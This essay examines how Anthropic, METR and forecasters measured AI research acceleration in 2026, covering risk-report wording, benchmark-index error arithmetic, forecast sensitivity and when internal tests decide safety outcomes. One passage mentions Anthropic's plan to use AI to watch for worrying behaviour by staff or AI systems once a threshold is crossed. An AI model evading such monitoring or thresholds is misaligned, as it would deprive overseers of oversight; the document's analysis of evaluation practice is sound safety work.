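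In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE reported that the company had not met the threshold, and quoted it as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR was also able to read Anthropic's private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, and Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed plausible.

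METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the speed-up. It argued that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

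Anthropic's sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a difference of 0.03 means nothing when the uncertainty is many times larger. Readers of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than the company's own analysis suggested. The fault was in the summary, which could mislead people even if every benchmark was right. METR did not find that Anthropic had definitely crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not done so in July.

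Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had to describe such risks. In the 26 October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. It also said in the amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

A second amendment on 10 November said that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The amendment came five days after METR's review, but the timing doesn't show that the review led to it. METR's criticism was about acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data by July, while the amendment's conclusion was based on expectations. The amendment is also consistent with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2,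 dated a day earlier, which says that this particular model had not met the threshold.

The date matters because crossing the threshold has consequences. Anthropic's policy describes a plan to record critical AI development work and to use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, nearly four months passed before it said so. It is unknown whether its safeguards would have been different in those months. In November it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination.

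### How an index can create or hide acceleration

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, one of the main public measurements in this dispute, combines many benchmark scores into a single scale for comparing models over time. Anthropic maintains its own version, the AECI. One bad benchmark affects an index less than it affects a single score, but an estimate of acceleration still depends on how the errors change over time.

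Let G₁ and G₂ be the true gains on the index in two successive years, and E₁ and E₂ the changes in its error during those years. The measured acceleration is

A = (G₂ + E₂) / (G₁ + E₁)

If the index is always five points too high, E₁ and E₂ are zero and the estimate is correct. Now suppose that models truly gain 10 points each year, but contamination adds 4 points in the second year. The index will show an acceleration of 1.4 when the true value is 1. If the true gain instead doubles from 10 points to 20, and contamination adds 5 points in the first year only, the measured acceleration is 1.33 (20 / 15) when the true value is 2. Correcting only the newest scores could make the estimate worse, since the old ones matter just as much.

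METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much such an estimate can depend on the assumptions behind it. Most of the evaluators judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On the AECI, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models. Other assumptions about the benchmark tasks' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

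The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make part of its apparent acceleration a measurement error. Other developers may also tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the lower estimate may be the misleading one. Measuring how much each developer tunes its models to benchmarks would therefore help in assessing risk.

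Nobody has shown that the figure of 1.9 is wrong, and METR's conclusion also draws on internal data and interviews. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors. As a result, outsiders can examine only the part that depends most on benchmarks.

#### From an index to a forecast

Forecasts can magnify an error in the index. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used its result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) to estimate how much AI speeds up individual researchers. Cotra reasons that AI progress comes from more computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate while overall progress doubles, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their own speed must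 rise even more. Cotra assumes a simple model in which labour and computing power matter about equally, so the required increase in labour is the square of the increase in the pace of new methods.

In symbols, let a be the overall acceleration and f the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. Then methods must improve r times as fast as before, and researchers must get L times as much done, where

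r = 1 + (a − 1) / f and L = r²

Cotra puts r at about 2 to 3, which makes L about 4 to 9, and then raises the estimate to around 10 because new ideas get harder to find. The table shows L for each of METR's estimates if f is one half.

| Estimate of overall acceleration | Pace of new methods (r) | Researchers' speed-up (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, lowest alternative | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4, all developers' models | 1.8 | 3.2 |
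| 1.9, main estimate | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9, highest alternative | 4.8 | 23 |

The highest estimate of acceleration is less than three times the lowest, but the highest speed-up is 16 times the lowest. An error that would hardly matter on a leaderboard could therefore greatly change a forecast. Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain, and points out that it roughly agrees with Anthropic staff, who said on average that internal models made them about 12 times faster. That figure came from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

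Other forecasts use the index repeatedly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI does more research, which raises the index again. An error in translating the index into research ability would affect every pass through the loop. Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, and as moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate by itself. Lower confidence in the second conclusion is sensible, since it requires more steps between the scores and the forecast.

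### When other evidence decides

A wrong score on a public benchmark may not often change major safety decisions, mainly because those decisions seldom depend on one benchmark. Developers also have private tests and experts who read the models' work, and they can run trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help.

An earlier risk report from Anthropic shows how a conclusion can still be accepted when some of the evidence for it is poor. In February 2026 the company argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the report. It still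 accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field.

METR found the miscount when it reviewed the report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for the expected changes but still objects to relying on such surveys. It also notes that the report did not cover the newer Claude Mythos Preview, so even a corrected report may describe models that are no longer the company's most capable.

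Internal tests can also trigger action after a public benchmark has failed. On 7 August 2026, a month after its audit of Pro, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), internal evaluations had found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI was evidently able to recognise a model it considered dangerous despite the faults in SWE-bench.

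Additional evidence protects against an error only if it doesn't contain the same error. One wrong score among the 212 that METR received for Mythos 5.1 would probably make little difference. But all 212 came from Anthropic, and a single cause can affect many scores, as memorized test items did for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. Private tests can also have the same faults as public ones.

Evaluators may also have fewer good sources of evidence to fall back on in future. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. That makes expert judgment more important, but experts base their views partly on test results.

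None of these cases shows a developer choosing weaker safeguards because it believed a discredited benchmark score. Showing that would require the score the developer used, its reasons for the decision, and a second decision made with the corrected score. Developers publish little of this. They could make it possible to check by stating, for each threshold, which results their conclusion depends on and how large an error would reverse it. If a critic later found an error that large, it would be clear from the developer's own statement that the decision needed to be reconsidered.
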